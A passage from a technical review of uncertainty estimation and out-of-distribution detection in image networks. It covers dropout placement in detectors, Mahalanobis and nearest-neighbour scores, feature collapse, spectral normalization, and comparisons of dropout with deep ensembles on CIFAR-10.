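| RT-DETRx, dropout | Last 6 | 0.20 | 0.484 | 0.088 | 0.726 |
| RT-DETRx, DropBlock | Last | 0.20 | 0.420 | 0.077 | 0.813 |
| RT-DETRx, stochastic depth | Last 6 | 0.20 | 0.463 | 0.073 | 0.784 |

The paper concludes that dropout is slightly more accurate, while stochastic depth generally gives better uncertainty estimates. Most rows in the table differ in several settings at once, including the confidence threshold below which the detector discards a detection. The paper found that this threshold affected the balance between accuracy and the rejection score more than any other setting.

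Two of the comparisons are better controlled. On RT-DETRx, dropout and stochastic depth used the same layers, drop rate, threshold and number of passes. Stochastic depth lowered detection accuracy by 0.021 and calibration error by 0.015, and raised the rejection score by 0.058. On Faster R-CNN, dropout and DropBlock had the same settings, and DropBlock was slightly better calibrated but worse on the other two measures. Even in these comparisons, the same drop rate doesn't produce the same amount of noise, because the methods remove groups of different sizes.

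On YOLOv8x and RT-DETRx, performance collapsed when DropBlock acted anywhere except the final layer of the feature extractor. On Faster R-CNN, DropBlock worked in all layers. The difference may come from the training. Faster R-CNN was retrained in full, but only the modified layers of the other two models were retrained, so their remaining layers could not adapt. The 2021 DropBlock paper used masks nearer the detection head and reported better results than with dropout. In the newer comparison, DropBlock made fewer false detections but missed more real objects.

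The best depth for ordinary dropout also varied between detectors. When dropout was applied to a single layer of YOLOv8x, using the last candidate layer instead of the first raised the rejection score from 0.725 to 0.824 but worsened the calibration error from 0.057 to 0.064. On RT-DETRx, the same change improved the rejection score from 0.822 to 0.894 and the calibration error from 0.073 to 0.042. On Faster R-CNN, the earlier layer was slightly better on both measures. These figures are averages over all settings that performed acceptably, so the averages for early and late layers may cover different drop rates and thresholds.

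The paper also tested the detectors on paintings, sketches, tattoos and other unusual pictures of familiar objects. With dropout, Faster R-CNN's detection accuracy fell from 0.270 on ordinary photographs to 0.064 on tattoos, and its predictive entropy rose from 0.80 to 1.57. RT-DETRx's accuracy fell from 0.449 to 0.137, but its entropy rose only from 0.094 to 0.125. The paper attributes the smaller rise to overconfidence. The way entropy is calculated may also contribute, because for RT-DETRx it is an average of separate entropies for every class, including the many with probabilities near zero. Dropout and stochastic depth behaved almost identically on these unusual pictures.

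All the uncertainty scores in this comparison come from the averaged prediction rather than the disagreement between passes, and it has no deterministic baseline. It is therefore better evidence about how each kind of mask changes a detector's predictions than about whether the disagreement is informative.

The table below lists the main placements, with failures that the formula predicts or that appeared in the experiments.

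| Placement | What varies between passes | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| On the input | The input and every later layer | A minimum spread that training can't remove, and no contribution from zero values |
| Early layers | Nearly all features | A large spread that doesn't concentrate on likely errors, at almost the full cost of each pass |
| After the feature extractor | The embedding that the head receives | The same spread for any two inputs with the same embedding, and poor calibration when locating objects |
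| Throughout the head | The embedding and the head's hidden layers | High uncertainty about every input if the layers are narrow |
| Before the last layer | Only the final weighted sum | Little or no spread when the embedding is small |
| Everywhere | All representations | Too much noise during training unless the drop rate is low |

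## Detecting unfamiliar inputs from hidden representations

When dropout is applied only just before the last layer, the spread between passes depends on the input only through its embedding. A detector can instead use the embedding directly. It runs the training data through the network once with dropout off, stores the embeddings or a summary of them, and scores each new input by how far its embedding lies from the stored ones. Scoring an input takes one deterministic pass, and the method works on an already trained network.

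### Distance from the class means

Embeddings vary much more in some directions than in others, so a straight-line distance can be misleading. The Mahalanobis distance corrects for this. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, turned it into a detector that stores one mean per class and one covariance matrix shared by all classes:

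$$\mu_c = \frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{n:\,y_n=c} h_n, \qquad \Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_c\sum_{n:\,y_n=c}(h_n-\mu_c)(h_n-\mu_c)^\top$$

Here $h_n$ is the embedding of training example $n$, and $N_c$ is the number of examples in class $c$. The score of a new embedding $h$ is its squared distance from the nearest class mean:

$$d^2(h) = \min_c\,(h-\mu_c)^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(h-\mu_c)$$

Suppose an embedding has only two numbers. Cats have a mean of (2, 2) and dogs a mean of (6, 6), and within each class both numbers have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.8. Then

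$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0.8\\ 0.8 & 1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma^{-1} = \frac{1}{0.36}\begin{pmatrix}1 & -0.8\\ -0.8 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

An image at (3, 3) differs from the cat mean by (1, 1), so its squared distance is (1 − 1.6 + 1)/0.36, or about 1.1. An image at (3, 1) differs by (1, −1), so its squared distance is (1 + 1.6 + 1)/0.36, or 10. Both images are the same straight-line distance from the cat mean, and both are farther from the dog mean. But the second image is much more unusual, because the two numbers usually rise and fall together in the training data.

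Lee and colleagues motivate the score with a link to softmax. If each class's embeddings followed a normal distribution with a covariance shared across classes, Bayes' rule would give class probabilities of exactly the softmax form. Many other distributions also give softmax probabilities, so a softmax classifier's embeddings need not be normal. Lee and colleagues' better evidence is that assigning each image to the nearest class mean, by Mahalanobis distance, was about as accurate as the softmax classifier. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022) tested embeddings for normality and rejected it for every class. With enough examples, such a test rejects normality even when the departure is small, so the result doesn't show how much the assumption harms the score.

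Lee and colleagues trained a 34-layer network on CIFAR-10 and used photographs of house numbers as the unfamiliar images. The last column gives the share of house numbers detected when the threshold accepts 95% of familiar images.

| Score | AUROC | House numbers detected |
|---|---|---|
| Top softmax probability | 0.899 | 32% |
| Mahalanobis, last hidden layer | 0.939 | 55% |
| Mahalanobis, with adjusted inputs | 0.983 | 92% |
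| Mahalanobis, several layers combined | 0.984 | 91% |
| Mahalanobis, both additions | 0.991 | 96% |

Adjusting the input and combining layers account for most of the improvement in detection. The input adjustment changes every pixel slightly to bring the image closer to its nearest class mean, which separated familiar and unfamiliar images further in these tests. It needs a gradient and a second forward pass. Combining layers requires a weight for each layer, which Lee and colleagues fitted on validation samples. They report that familiar data alone can be enough for tuning, but a detector tuned on one kind of unfamiliar image can be expected to do worse on other kinds.

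### Distance from the nearest training examples

A nearest-neighbour score doesn't assume that each class's embeddings form a particular shape. Sun and colleagues scale every embedding to length 1 and score an input by the straight-line distance from its embedding to the $k$-th closest training embedding. The square of this distance is 2 minus twice the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings, so only their directions matter. A cosine of 0.9 gives a distance of about 0.45, and a cosine of 0.5 gives a distance of 1. Using the 50th neighbour, as they did for CIFAR-10, prevents a few odd training images from making a strange input look familiar.

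The method needs more storage than the Mahalanobis score. With 50,000 training images and embeddings of 512 numbers, it stores 25.6 million numbers, while the Mahalanobis score for ten classes stores about 267,000. Sun and colleagues point out that the lookup takes only milliseconds with fast search software.

The table compares the scores on an 18-layer network trained on CIFAR-10. It gives the share of unfamiliar images that the detector wrongly accepted when it accepted 95% of familiar ones, so lower is better. The last two rows use contrastive training, which pulls embeddings of the same class together and pushes different classes apart.

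| Score | House numbers | Textures | Scenery | Average of five sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top softmax probability | 60% | 66% | 62% | 58% |
| Mahalanobis | 9% | 23% | 84% | 38% |
| Nearest neighbour | 28% | 27% | 48% | 29% |
| Mahalanobis, contrastive training | 2% | 13% | 28% | 17% |
| Nearest neighbour, contrastive training | 2% | 8% | 23% | 11% |

Sun and colleagues conclude that the nearest-neighbour score is better. This is true on average, but with ordinary training the Mahalanobis score was much better on house numbers and slightly better on textures. It did worse than softmax confidence on a few sets, such as scenery, which lowered its average. The training method mattered more than the choice of distance. Unfamiliar inputs that resemble the training data remained hard to detect, and even the best combination of training method and distance accepted 39% of CIFAR-100 images.

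### A density for each class

A third option is to fit a separate normal distribution $q(h \mid c)$ to each class and add them up, weighted by how common the classes are:

$$q(h) = \sum_c P(c)\,q(h \mid c)$$

A low density marks an unfamiliar input. Giving each class its own covariance lets the model represent both compact and diffuse classes, but it requires far more data. The covariance matrix for a 512-dimensional representation has 131,328 distinct entries. CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per class, so the estimated matrix can't be inverted without reducing the number of dimensions or adding a correction.

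Density also doesn't measure how typical an input is of its class, so an ordinary member of a diffuse class can look less familiar than an odd member of a compact one. Suppose two equally common, well-separated classes vary along one direction, with standard deviations of 1 and 3. The density at the diffuse class's mean is a third of the density at the compact class's mean, and lower than the density one standard deviation away from the compact mean. In ten such directions, the factor of 3 becomes $3^{10}$, or about 59,000.

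### What shallow and deep layers reveal

All of these scores can use any layer. Postels, Blum and colleagues (2020), in *The Hidden Uncertainty in a Neural Network's Activations*, studied how the choice of layer affects them. They reduced each layer's activations to fewer dimensions and fitted a mixture of five normal distributions to each class. Their epistemic score was the negative logarithm of the overall density. For the aleatoric score, they applied Bayes' rule to the class densities and took the entropy of the resulting class probabilities.

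They expected shallow and deep layers to behave differently because a deterministic layer can lose information about its input but can't add any. Shallow layers should therefore register more kinds of change, including ones that don't matter for the task. These are some of the AUROCs for networks with 18 main layers, where the numbering also counts other operations:

| Training data | Unfamiliar images | Layer 1 | Layer 9 | Layer 19 | Layer 34 |
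|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 | 0.991 | 0.974 | 0.934 | 0.907 |
| House numbers | House numbers turned by 90° | 0.615 | 0.646 | 0.689 | 0.918 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.042 | 0.029 | 0.091 | 0.736 |
| CIFAR-10 | STL-10 photographs | 0.790 | 0.871 | 0.821 | 0.651 |
| CIFAR-10 | White noise | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.681 |

The first layer detected noise perfectly but barely detected rotation. Its filters respond to small features such as edges, which a rotated digit still has. The deepest layer detected rotation much better than the first layer did, but noise less well. It has only ten outputs, so it is presumably the layer of class scores rather than the embedding before it.

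The results for house numbers are worse than chance at the first three depths. An AUROC of 0.042 means that a house number scored as more familiar than a CIFAR-10 test image in about 96% of pairs. Postels and colleagues connect this with a known weakness of models that estimate the density of images. A likely reason is that house-number photographs are plainer, so their early activations vary less and lie close to the average. In one dimension, if familiar activations have a standard deviation of 1 and unfamiliar ones have the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.3, the AUROC of a density score is 0.19, and more dimensions of this kind would lower it further.

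Deeper layers gave better aleatoric scores. When Postels and colleagues used these scores to discard the highest-scoring images, accuracy on the rest rose about as much as with established methods, while scores from shallow layers could perform badly. Separating a hard-to-classify 4 from an easy one requires class information, which is easier to model after the network has removed most other variation. Scores from deep layers were also less sensitive to slightly rotated digits and noisy house numbers that the network could still classify correctly.

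Postels and colleagues use this to argue that detecting unfamiliar inputs and estimating epistemic uncertainty are different tasks. STL-10 illustrates the difference, since nine of its ten classes also occur in CIFAR-10. A detector that flags STL-10 photographs has found a change of source, but if the network classifies them correctly, its uncertainty should be fairly low. The best layer therefore depends on whether the user wants to find changed inputs or unreliable predictions.

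### Feature collapse

Training pushes a classifier to discard information that doesn't help separate its classes. Variation that reaches the class scores without helping to predict the label tends to raise the loss, and weight decay shrinks weights that don't help reduce it. A network that can tell cats from dogs by their ears doesn't need to represent wings. An airplane whose tail fin activates the detectors for pointed ears could then be embedded among the cats. This mapping of unfamiliar inputs onto the same embeddings as familiar ones is called feature collapse.

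Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network on the airplanes, cats and trucks of CIFAR-10, where it reached 95% accuracy, and then tested it on dogs. The embeddings of dogs almost entirely overlapped with those of cats, and the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.537. The training task did not require the network to learn the features that distinguish dogs from cats.

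Distance, density and softmax scores can't distinguish two inputs that have the same embedding, and neither can dropout masks applied to that embedding. An earlier layer may still represent the inputs differently, which is a good reason to combine layers. The alternative is to train the network to keep their embeddings different.

### Networks that preserve distances

Distance-preserving methods try to keep the feature extractor $g$ within two limits for any pair of inputs $x$ and $x'$:

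$$a\,\lVert x-x'\rVert \;\le\; \lVert g(x)-g(x')\rVert \;\le\; b\,\lVert x-x'\rVert$$

The lower limit $a$ prevents different inputs from merging, and the upper limit $b$ prevents tiny changes from moving the embedding a long way. Three well-known methods differ in how they enforce the limits and in how they score the embedding:

| Method | Constraint during training | Uncertainty score |
|---|---|---|
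| DUQ (deterministic uncertainty quantification) | A penalty on the gradient of the output with respect to the input | Distance from the nearest class centre |
| SNGP (spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process) | Spectral normalization with skip connections | Uncertainty of an approximate Gaussian process in the last layer |
| Deep Deterministic Uncertainty | Spectral normalization with skip connections | Density of the embedding under one normal distribution per class |

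DUQ, which van Amersfoort and colleagues introduced in 2020, replaces softmax with class scores that decrease with distance from the class centres, as in a radial basis function network. An input far from every centre gets a low score for all classes. A gradient penalty keeps the output sensitive to changes in the input at the training points, but does not guarantee this sensitivity elsewhere.

SNGP, from Liu and colleagues in the same year, limits the layers themselves. The spectral norm of a weight matrix is its largest singular value, which is the most the matrix can stretch any vector. *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes spectral normalization as dividing the weights by this norm throughout training. On its own, this limits only how much a layer can increase the distance between inputs, not how much it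 can reduce it. A matrix that keeps the first coordinate and deletes the second has a spectral norm of 1, but it maps (0, 5) and (0, 0) to the same point. *Uncertainty Estimation by Density Aware Evidential Deep Learning* (2024), which uses the technique for another kind of model, also describes it as bounding embedding distances by input distances.

The lower limit comes from the skip connections. If a block computes $x + F(x)$ and $F$ can stretch distances by at most a factor $s < 1$, then

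$$(1-s)\,\lVert x-x'\rVert \;\le\; \lVert (x+F(x))-(x'+F(x'))\rVert \;\le\; (1+s)\,\lVert x-x'\rVert$$

The skip connection carries forward the difference between two inputs, and the branch can cancel at most a share $s$ of it, so the inputs can't merge. But this guarantee weakens quickly with depth. With $s = 0.5$, ten blocks can shrink a distance by a factor of about 1,000 or stretch it by a factor of about 58.

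*On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) compared feature extractors with and without these constraints on a small artificial dataset. A Gaussian process on top of a plain network gave low uncertainty even far from the training data. With skip connections and spectral normalization, the uncertainty was close to ideal. The paper also found that SNGP applies spectral normalization to the convolutions but not to the batch normalization layers. A batch normalization layer that divides by a standard deviation of 0.1 stretches distances tenfold unless its learned scale compensates, so the paper limits that scale as well.

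*Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) uses a simpler output. It trains an ordinary softmax classifier with the same constraints, then fits the class densities without tuning on unfamiliar examples. Users should rely on the softmax probabilities, including their aleatoric uncertainty, only when the density is high. The paper reports that this method performs about as well as deep ensembles of separately trained networks, which need several times as much computation for training and prediction.

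There are reasons to doubt that the constraints work as derived. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, while a typical embedding has 512. No continuous function can map a full 3,072-dimensional region into 512 dimensions without mapping some different inputs to the same point, so the lower limit can't hold for the whole extractor, even if it holds for each block that keeps the dimension. It might still hold among natural photographs, which vary in fewer ways than arbitrary pixels, but unfamiliar inputs may not resemble natural photographs.

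The pixel distance between two images is also a poor measure of how similar their content is. Moving a dog a few pixels to the left can change the pixel values more than replacing its face with a cat's. A network that preserved pixel distances would have to keep a lot of variation that is irrelevant to detecting unfamiliar inputs.

Postels and colleagues also warn that tuning the constraint to improve detection may worsen uncertainty estimates near the training data. They tested this with a related remedy, an added loss that makes the hidden layer retain enough information to reconstruct the image. Even a small weight on this loss improved the detection of unfamiliar images without a noticeable fall in accuracy. But different weights gave very different scores for slightly altered images, while the network's accuracy on those images stayed the same, so accuracy couldn't be used to choose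 the right weight. *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks* still treated feature collapse as a challenge in 2025.

### The wrong question

Li and colleagues argue that no such adjustment can fix the underlying problem, which is that a distance score measures whether an input's features are atypical, while the user wants to know whether the input comes from another distribution. They identify two ways the answers to these questions can differ.

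Detection can fail because a network's features don't distinguish unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones. Li and colleagues tested this with four ImageNet-trained networks and three unfamiliar datasets: textures, photographs of plants and animals, and ImageNet-OOD, which contains objects outside the thousand training classes. For each network and dataset, they trained a linear classifier to separate familiar from unfamiliar embeddings, using labelled examples of both, which a real detector never has. Even this classifier could not cleanly separate the harder datasets from ImageNet, and Li and colleagues call its remaining error irreducible.

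In the second case, the features do distinguish the inputs, but the detector has no information about which directions separate them. Suppose an embedding has 512 independent directions with a variance of 1, and unfamiliar inputs are shifted by three standard deviations in one of them. The squared Mahalanobis distance averages 512 for familiar inputs and 521 for unfamiliar ones, with a standard deviation of about 32 for both, so its AUROC is only 0.58. A detector that used only the informative direction would have an AUROC of 0.97.

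Li and colleagues measured this loss by using the unfamiliar data to help choose the detector's directions. They kept between 32 and 256 principal components, the directions of greatest variation in the familiar and unfamiliar embeddings together, and picked the number that worked best. The AUROC of the Mahalanobis score rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. Directions chosen for one unfamiliar dataset made detection worse on the others, so no single best set could be fixed in advance.

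Li and colleagues also give a one-dimensional example in which a better model of the familiar data makes a worse detector. Familiar inputs are normal with mean 0, unfamiliar ones are normal with mean 2, and both have a standard deviation of 1. The correct density for the familiar inputs ranks inputs by distance from 0 and has an AUROC of 0.86. A badly wrong density centred far to the left ranks larger values as more unfamiliar and has an AUROC of 0.92. With real embeddings, too, as they replaced the fitted covariance with one that treats all directions alike, the model fitted the familiar data worse but detected ImageNet-OOD better.

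In the one-dimensional example, the correct density would do better if the unfamiliar inputs had a mean of −2 instead. Its AUROC would stay at 0.86, while the wrong density's would fall to 0.08. A general distance is somewhat less accurate on each kind of unfamiliar input than a detector designed for that kind, but it works on many kinds. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an input is unfamiliar depends on the distribution of unfamiliar inputs. Any detector therefore needs some assumption about that distribution, which is unknown for inputs that nobody anticipated.

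"Irreducible" is also too strong a word for the oracle's error. The oracle is a linear classifier, so it can separate two groups only with a flat boundary. If familiar embeddings formed a ball and unfamiliar ones a shell around it, the oracle would do little better than chance, while the Mahalanobis score could separate them perfectly. The measured error also applies only to the last hidden layer. It is good evidence that embeddings overlap, and the dogs and cats confirm that they can, but it isn't a lower bound on the error of every method that uses hidden representations.

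How much the mismatch matters depends on the kind of change. For scans from a new hospital, ordinary-looking features may be a good reason not to raise an alarm, because the classifier uses the same features and may well be right. For an unseen class, every label the classifier can assign is wrong. The critique is strongest here, because the most misleading inputs are those with ordinary-looking features, which the detector misses and for which the classifier gives no other warning.

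Training on more classes reduces the problem, because a network that must separate a thousand classes has to learn many more features than one that separates three. Li and colleagues agree that pre-training on many classes generally helps, but in their tests of larger models, even one pre-trained on an internet-scale collection of images had more than 5% error from overlapping features on ImageNet-OOD. Some apparent gains arose because models had been pre-trained on the larger version of ImageNet from which ImageNet-OOD is drawn, and so had already seen such images.

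Adding an extra class for "anything else" still requires assumptions. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognize keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. It correctly put bottles and cans in the extra class but had trouble with hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

### Matching the detector to the network

If the best distance depends on both the network and the unfamiliar inputs, rankings of detectors should change from study to study. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, compared 22 detection scores to see whether the changes follow a pattern. They trained a convolutional network, VGG-13, with three methods and fine-tuned a pre-trained vision transformer. The training sets were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-100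 with 20 broad classes, and Tiny ImageNet. They sorted the unfamiliar datasets into near, middle and far groups by distance in the embedding space of CLIP, a separate model trained on images and text.

For the convolutional network, scores based on the class outputs did best on near datasets, while scores that compare embeddings with class means, decision boundaries or neighbours did best on far ones. For the transformer, most of the best scores measured how badly a few principal components reconstruct an embedding. No score was best everywhere, which fits the argument of Li and colleagues.

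Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier relate these differences to neural collapse, the tendency of a well-trained classifier's embeddings to concentrate around their class means. Feature collapse is a different problem, which concerns unfamiliar inputs. Tight clusters of familiar inputs can make detection easier because they leave more empty space around them. Networks with similar measures of neural collapse tended to have similar rankings of detectors, with correlations between 0.37 and 0.70. The rankings varied with the training method, not with whether training had used dropout. All the tests used deterministic passes.

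They then used the collapse measures to predict a shortlist of good detection scores for a new network, without any unfamiliar data. They trained the predictor on VGG-13 and used it to choose about eight of the 22 scores for each of a set of ResNet-18 networks. They measured success by the gap in performance between the best score on the shortlist and the best of all 22. The shortlist reduced this gap by 55% on near datasets, 75% on middle ones and 80% on far ones, compared with always using the strongest single score.

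Much of that improvement comes from choosing eight scores instead of one, since random shortlists of eight achieved between 54% and 81% of the reduction. The user must still choose a detector from the shortlist, and the measure assumes that they choose the best one. On 47 ImageNet models and on fine-tuned transformers, the predictor did about as well as a random shortlist, so the method seems useful only between closely related convolutional networks.

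Another of their results partly answers Li and colleagues. They used only familiar data to remove the weaker principal components from the embeddings, and this improved the Mahalanobis score of convolutional networks in 50 of 64 comparisons. The score divides the squared deviation in each direction by the variance in that direction, so a deviation of 0.1 where the variance is 0.0001 adds 100. Removing such directions can reduce noise without any knowledge of the unfamiliar inputs. The improved Mahalanobis score was still not among the best detectors for those networks.

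### Scattered activations in a group of images

Ponde, Agarwal and Banerjee (2026), in *Are You Thinking What I'm Thinking?*, looked at groups of images instead of single ones. They recorded the embeddings of 100 images from each group in ResNet-50 and MobileNetV2, two convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. The familiar groups were cats, dogs and cars, and the groups outside the training classes were microscopy images and rangoli, a South Asian art form made of geometric and floral patterns.

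They divided each embedding by its sum, which turns it into a list of shares $P_j$. The average embedding of a group, scaled in the same way, gave a typical pattern $Q_j$. The KL divergence then measures how far an image departs from the pattern:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \sum_j P_j \ln\frac{P_j}{Q_j}$$

If the typical pattern is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), an image with the same shares has a divergence of 0, and an image with shares of (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) has a divergence of 0.27.

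Images of cats, dogs and cars were close to the patterns of their own groups, and cats were more like dogs than like cars. Rangoli and microscopy images were much farther from theirs. The networks also gave the unfamiliar images more varied labels. After Ponde and colleagues merged related labels, such as different dog breeds, the five most common labels covered 37% to 63% of the images in the unfamiliar groups, compared with 89% to 99% in the familiar ones.

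Two further tests compared images within a single category. Images of Turkish roads diverged more from the pattern for Indian roads than other images of Indian roads did, though the images came from different collections, so cameras and framing may explain some of this. Images of sleeping and standing cats diverged almost equally from the pattern for sleeping cats, which is reasonable for a network that only has to recognize cats. The embeddings may still contain information about pose, because a classifier trained on the two groups might find a direction that this measure averages away.

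Coherence is measured over a group of images, so it can't be used on its own to detect a single unfamiliar input. To calculate it for rangoli, Ponde and colleagues needed 100 images that they already knew to be rangoli. With only one new image, a detector would have to compare it with the patterns of familiar classes. Rangoli images can be far from one another while each lies close to some familiar class, which is consistent with their scattered labels. Unfamiliar images can also lie close together, as the dogs did in the airplane, cat and truck experiment, where they landed in the cat cluster.

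Even a clear difference between group averages may be of little use for telling whether an individual image is unfamiliar. Suppose divergences average 1.0 for familiar images and 1.2 for unfamiliar ones, with a standard deviation of 0.4 in both groups. With 100 images in each group, the averages differ by 3.5 standard errors, which is strong evidence of a difference. But a detector that scored each image by its divergence would have an AUROC of only 0.64.

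## Dropout disagreement compared with other detectors

Researchers often compare dropout disagreement with softmax confidence, distance scores and ensembles of separately trained networks. How these methods rank depends partly on the task, and many papers treat three different tasks as one.

### Three different tasks

One task is to spot errors on inputs from the training distribution, where a good uncertainty score ranks the misclassified inputs above the rest. A second is to stay calibrated as noise, blur or rain gradually degrades the inputs. If accuracy falls from 95% to 73% in heavy rain, average confidence should also fall to 73%. A third is to flag unfamiliar inputs, such as objects from classes absent from the training data.

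Success at one task doesn't guarantee success at the others. Suppose a classifier correctly labels 90% of photographs taken in light fog and assigns every prediction a confidence of 0.9. It is perfectly calibrated on these photographs, but its confidence has an AUROC of 0.5 for finding errors because right and wrong predictions have the same score. A fog detector would perfectly separate these photographs from clear ones, but would be no better at finding the wrong predictions among them.

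### Why separately trained networks disagree more

Each ensemble in these comparisons consists of several networks, often five, with the same architecture and training data but different random starting weights. Their predictions replace those from the dropout passes, so the same entropy and variance scores apply.

The spread between members depends on how many errors they share. Suppose each member's error has variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two members have correlation $\rho$. For $T$ members, on average,

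$$\text{variance between members} = \sigma^2(1-\rho), \qquad \text{error variance of the average} = \sigma^2\Big(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{T}\Big)$$

This example uses invented correlations and sets $\sigma^2 = 1$. Twenty dropout passes with a correlation of 0.9 have a variance between passes of 0.1, but the error variance of their average is 0.905, about nine times as large. Five separate networks with a correlation of 0.5 have a variance of 0.5 between them, and the error variance of their average is 0.6. Shared errors move all the predictions together, so the spread doesn't reflect them and extra passes don't reduce them.

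Dropout passes probably share many errors because they use the same trained weights. *Ex uno plures* (2021) found significantly less diversity among them than among separately trained networks, and suggested that the shared weights and common training run were likely causes. Networks with different starting weights can learn different features, which would explain why the predictions of the networks that Djupskås and colleagues pooled diverged on inputs far from the training data.

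A ten-class network that guessed at random would disagree with any other network on 90% of images, so *Deep Ensembles* (Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan, 2019) compares methods on both diversity and accuracy. It finds that training from different random starting weights produces more independent predictions than any of the popular methods that sample networks around one trained solution. According to *Ex uno plures*, raising the drop rate increases diversity but often makes the individual networks much worse.

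The same paper proposes orthogonal dropout, which replaces random masks with a small set of fixed masks that don't overlap. Each mask defines a nearly independent network, which can have its own batch normalization layers. The drawback is that each network is much smaller than the full one. If two neighbouring layers of 800 units are each split into four groups of 200, each small network uses 40,000 of the 640,000 weights between the layers, and all four together use only a quarter of them.

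### Benchmarks from 2016 to 2019

In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016), Lakshminarayanan and colleagues proposed using ensembles, already a common way to improve accuracy, to measure uncertainty. They trained each network with a proper scoring rule, a loss that is lowest on average when the network reports the true probabilities. Negative log-likelihood is one example. They also tried adding adversarial examples to the training data. They compared their ensembles with approximate Bayesian methods on classification and regression benchmarks, and measured uncertainty on ImageNet, which they believed nobody had done before.

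*The Power of Ensembles for Active Learning in Image Classification* (Beluch et al., 2018) compared ensembles with Monte Carlo dropout and geometric methods for active learning. Ensembles performed better and gave better-calibrated uncertainty. On CIFAR-10, they reached 90% accuracy with about 12,200 labelled images, roughly a quarter of the training set. They also helped counteract class imbalance in a large collection of eye scans.

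Active learning results are indirect evidence about all three tasks, because an image may be useful to label either because the network gets it wrong or because it is unlike those already chosen. *Efficacy of Bayesian Neural Networks in Active Learning* (2021) argues that dropout is only a special case of a Bayesian neural network, so a method that outperforms dropout may not outperform Bayesian networks in general. It reports that a Bayesian network with a more flexible weight distribution did better than both ensembles and dropout.

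Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, addressed the second task by comparing Bayesian and non-Bayesian methods on several classification problems. They measured how accuracy and calibration changed as the test data moved away from the training data. To their knowledge, it was the first rigorous large-scale comparison of this kind. In the same year, Fort and colleagues wrote that Bayesian neural networks performed worse than ensembles in practice, particularly when the data had shifted.

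### A comparison on CIFAR-10

Ray (2026), in *Don't Collapse Your Features*, compared dropout, ensembles and distance scores using ResNet-18 networks trained on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images. The unfamiliar inputs were house numbers, random noise, and images from 50 CIFAR-100 classes such as flowers, fruits and insects. CIFAR-100 is normally considered close to CIFAR-10, but Ray removed the most similar classes, which probably made the test easier.

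The dropout network had a single dropout layer just before the classifier, with a drop rate of 0.5. Its score was the mutual information over 20 passes. The ensemble had five networks, and its score was the variance of the class probabilities, summed over the classes. The table gives AUROCs.

| Score | House numbers (far) | CIFAR-100 (near) | Noise (far) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.859 | 0.827 | 0.914 | 0.867 |
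| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.875 | 0.839 | 0.905 | 0.873 |
| Ensemble | 0.877 | 0.878 | 0.893 | 0.883 |
| Mahalanobis, last layer | 0.607 | 0.575 | 0.856 | 0.679 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.850 | 0.849 | 0.991 | 0.897 |
| Ray's method, two layers | 0.937 | 0.908 | 1.000 | 0.948 |

Dropout's average is only 0.007 above that of softmax confidence, and this gain may not come from the disagreement between passes. The dropout network classified 93.0% of test images correctly, compared with 87.1% for the network used for the softmax score. Adding one dropout layer rarely raises accuracy this much. Ray stopped training when the validation loss had not improved for ten epochs, which may have ended the softmax network's training too early. A better baseline would be the dropout network's softmax confidence in a deterministic pass.

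The ensemble was clearly better than dropout only on the near images, where its AUROC was 0.039 higher. When Ray trained a version of his own method five times, its AUROC on these images had a standard deviation of 0.004, so retraining alone would probably not produce a gap that large. The ensemble's lead on house numbers was a negligible 0.0015, and it was slightly behind on noise. It did well on near images even though its spread was a noisier estimate, based on only five predictions. By the earlier formula for normally distributed outputs, an estimated standard deviation is off by about 35% with five members and 16% with 20 passes.

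On familiar images, the average of the dropout passes had a calibration error of 0.035, compared with 0.022 for the softmax network and 0.021 for the ensemble. Its log-likelihood was −0.26, better than the softmax network's −0.38, probably because its predictions were more accurate. The ensemble had the best log-likelihood, −0.16.

These results apply only to last-layer dropout, where the spread depends on the same embedding as the last-layer distance scores. The test can't show whether masks in earlier layers would detect unfamiliar inputs whose final embeddings are similar to those of familiar ones.

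### What made the two-layer method better

Ray's method takes features from an early and a late part of the network, combines them and scales them to unit length. It then computes the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean. A small additional network turns this distance, the similarity to the class means and the entropy of the prediction into a final score.

Ray trained that additional network on familiar images, plus 5,000 house numbers and 2,000 noise images. The test used different house-number pictures from the same collection, so only the CIFAR-100 column tests the method on a kind of unfamiliar image it had not trained on. The method's AUROC there was 0.908, still higher than the ensemble's 0.878.

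The house-number examples made little difference. A version trained with noise as the only unfamiliar input had an AUROC of 0.922 on house numbers, slightly higher than the 0.916 of the matching version trained with both. The paper's text says the AUROC fell to 0.891 without the house-number examples, but its results table gives that figure for CIFAR-100.

Combining layers also explains little of the improvement. When Ray used only the late features in another test, the average AUROC fell from 0.937 to 0.927, still far above the 0.679 of the ordinary last-layer Mahalanobis score. Most of the gap must come from other differences, such as the scaling, the additional network or the better-trained classifier. The ordinary score used the network with 87.1% accuracy, and its 0.607 on house numbers is surprisingly low, given that Lee and colleagues got 0.939 with the last hidden layer of a larger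 network.

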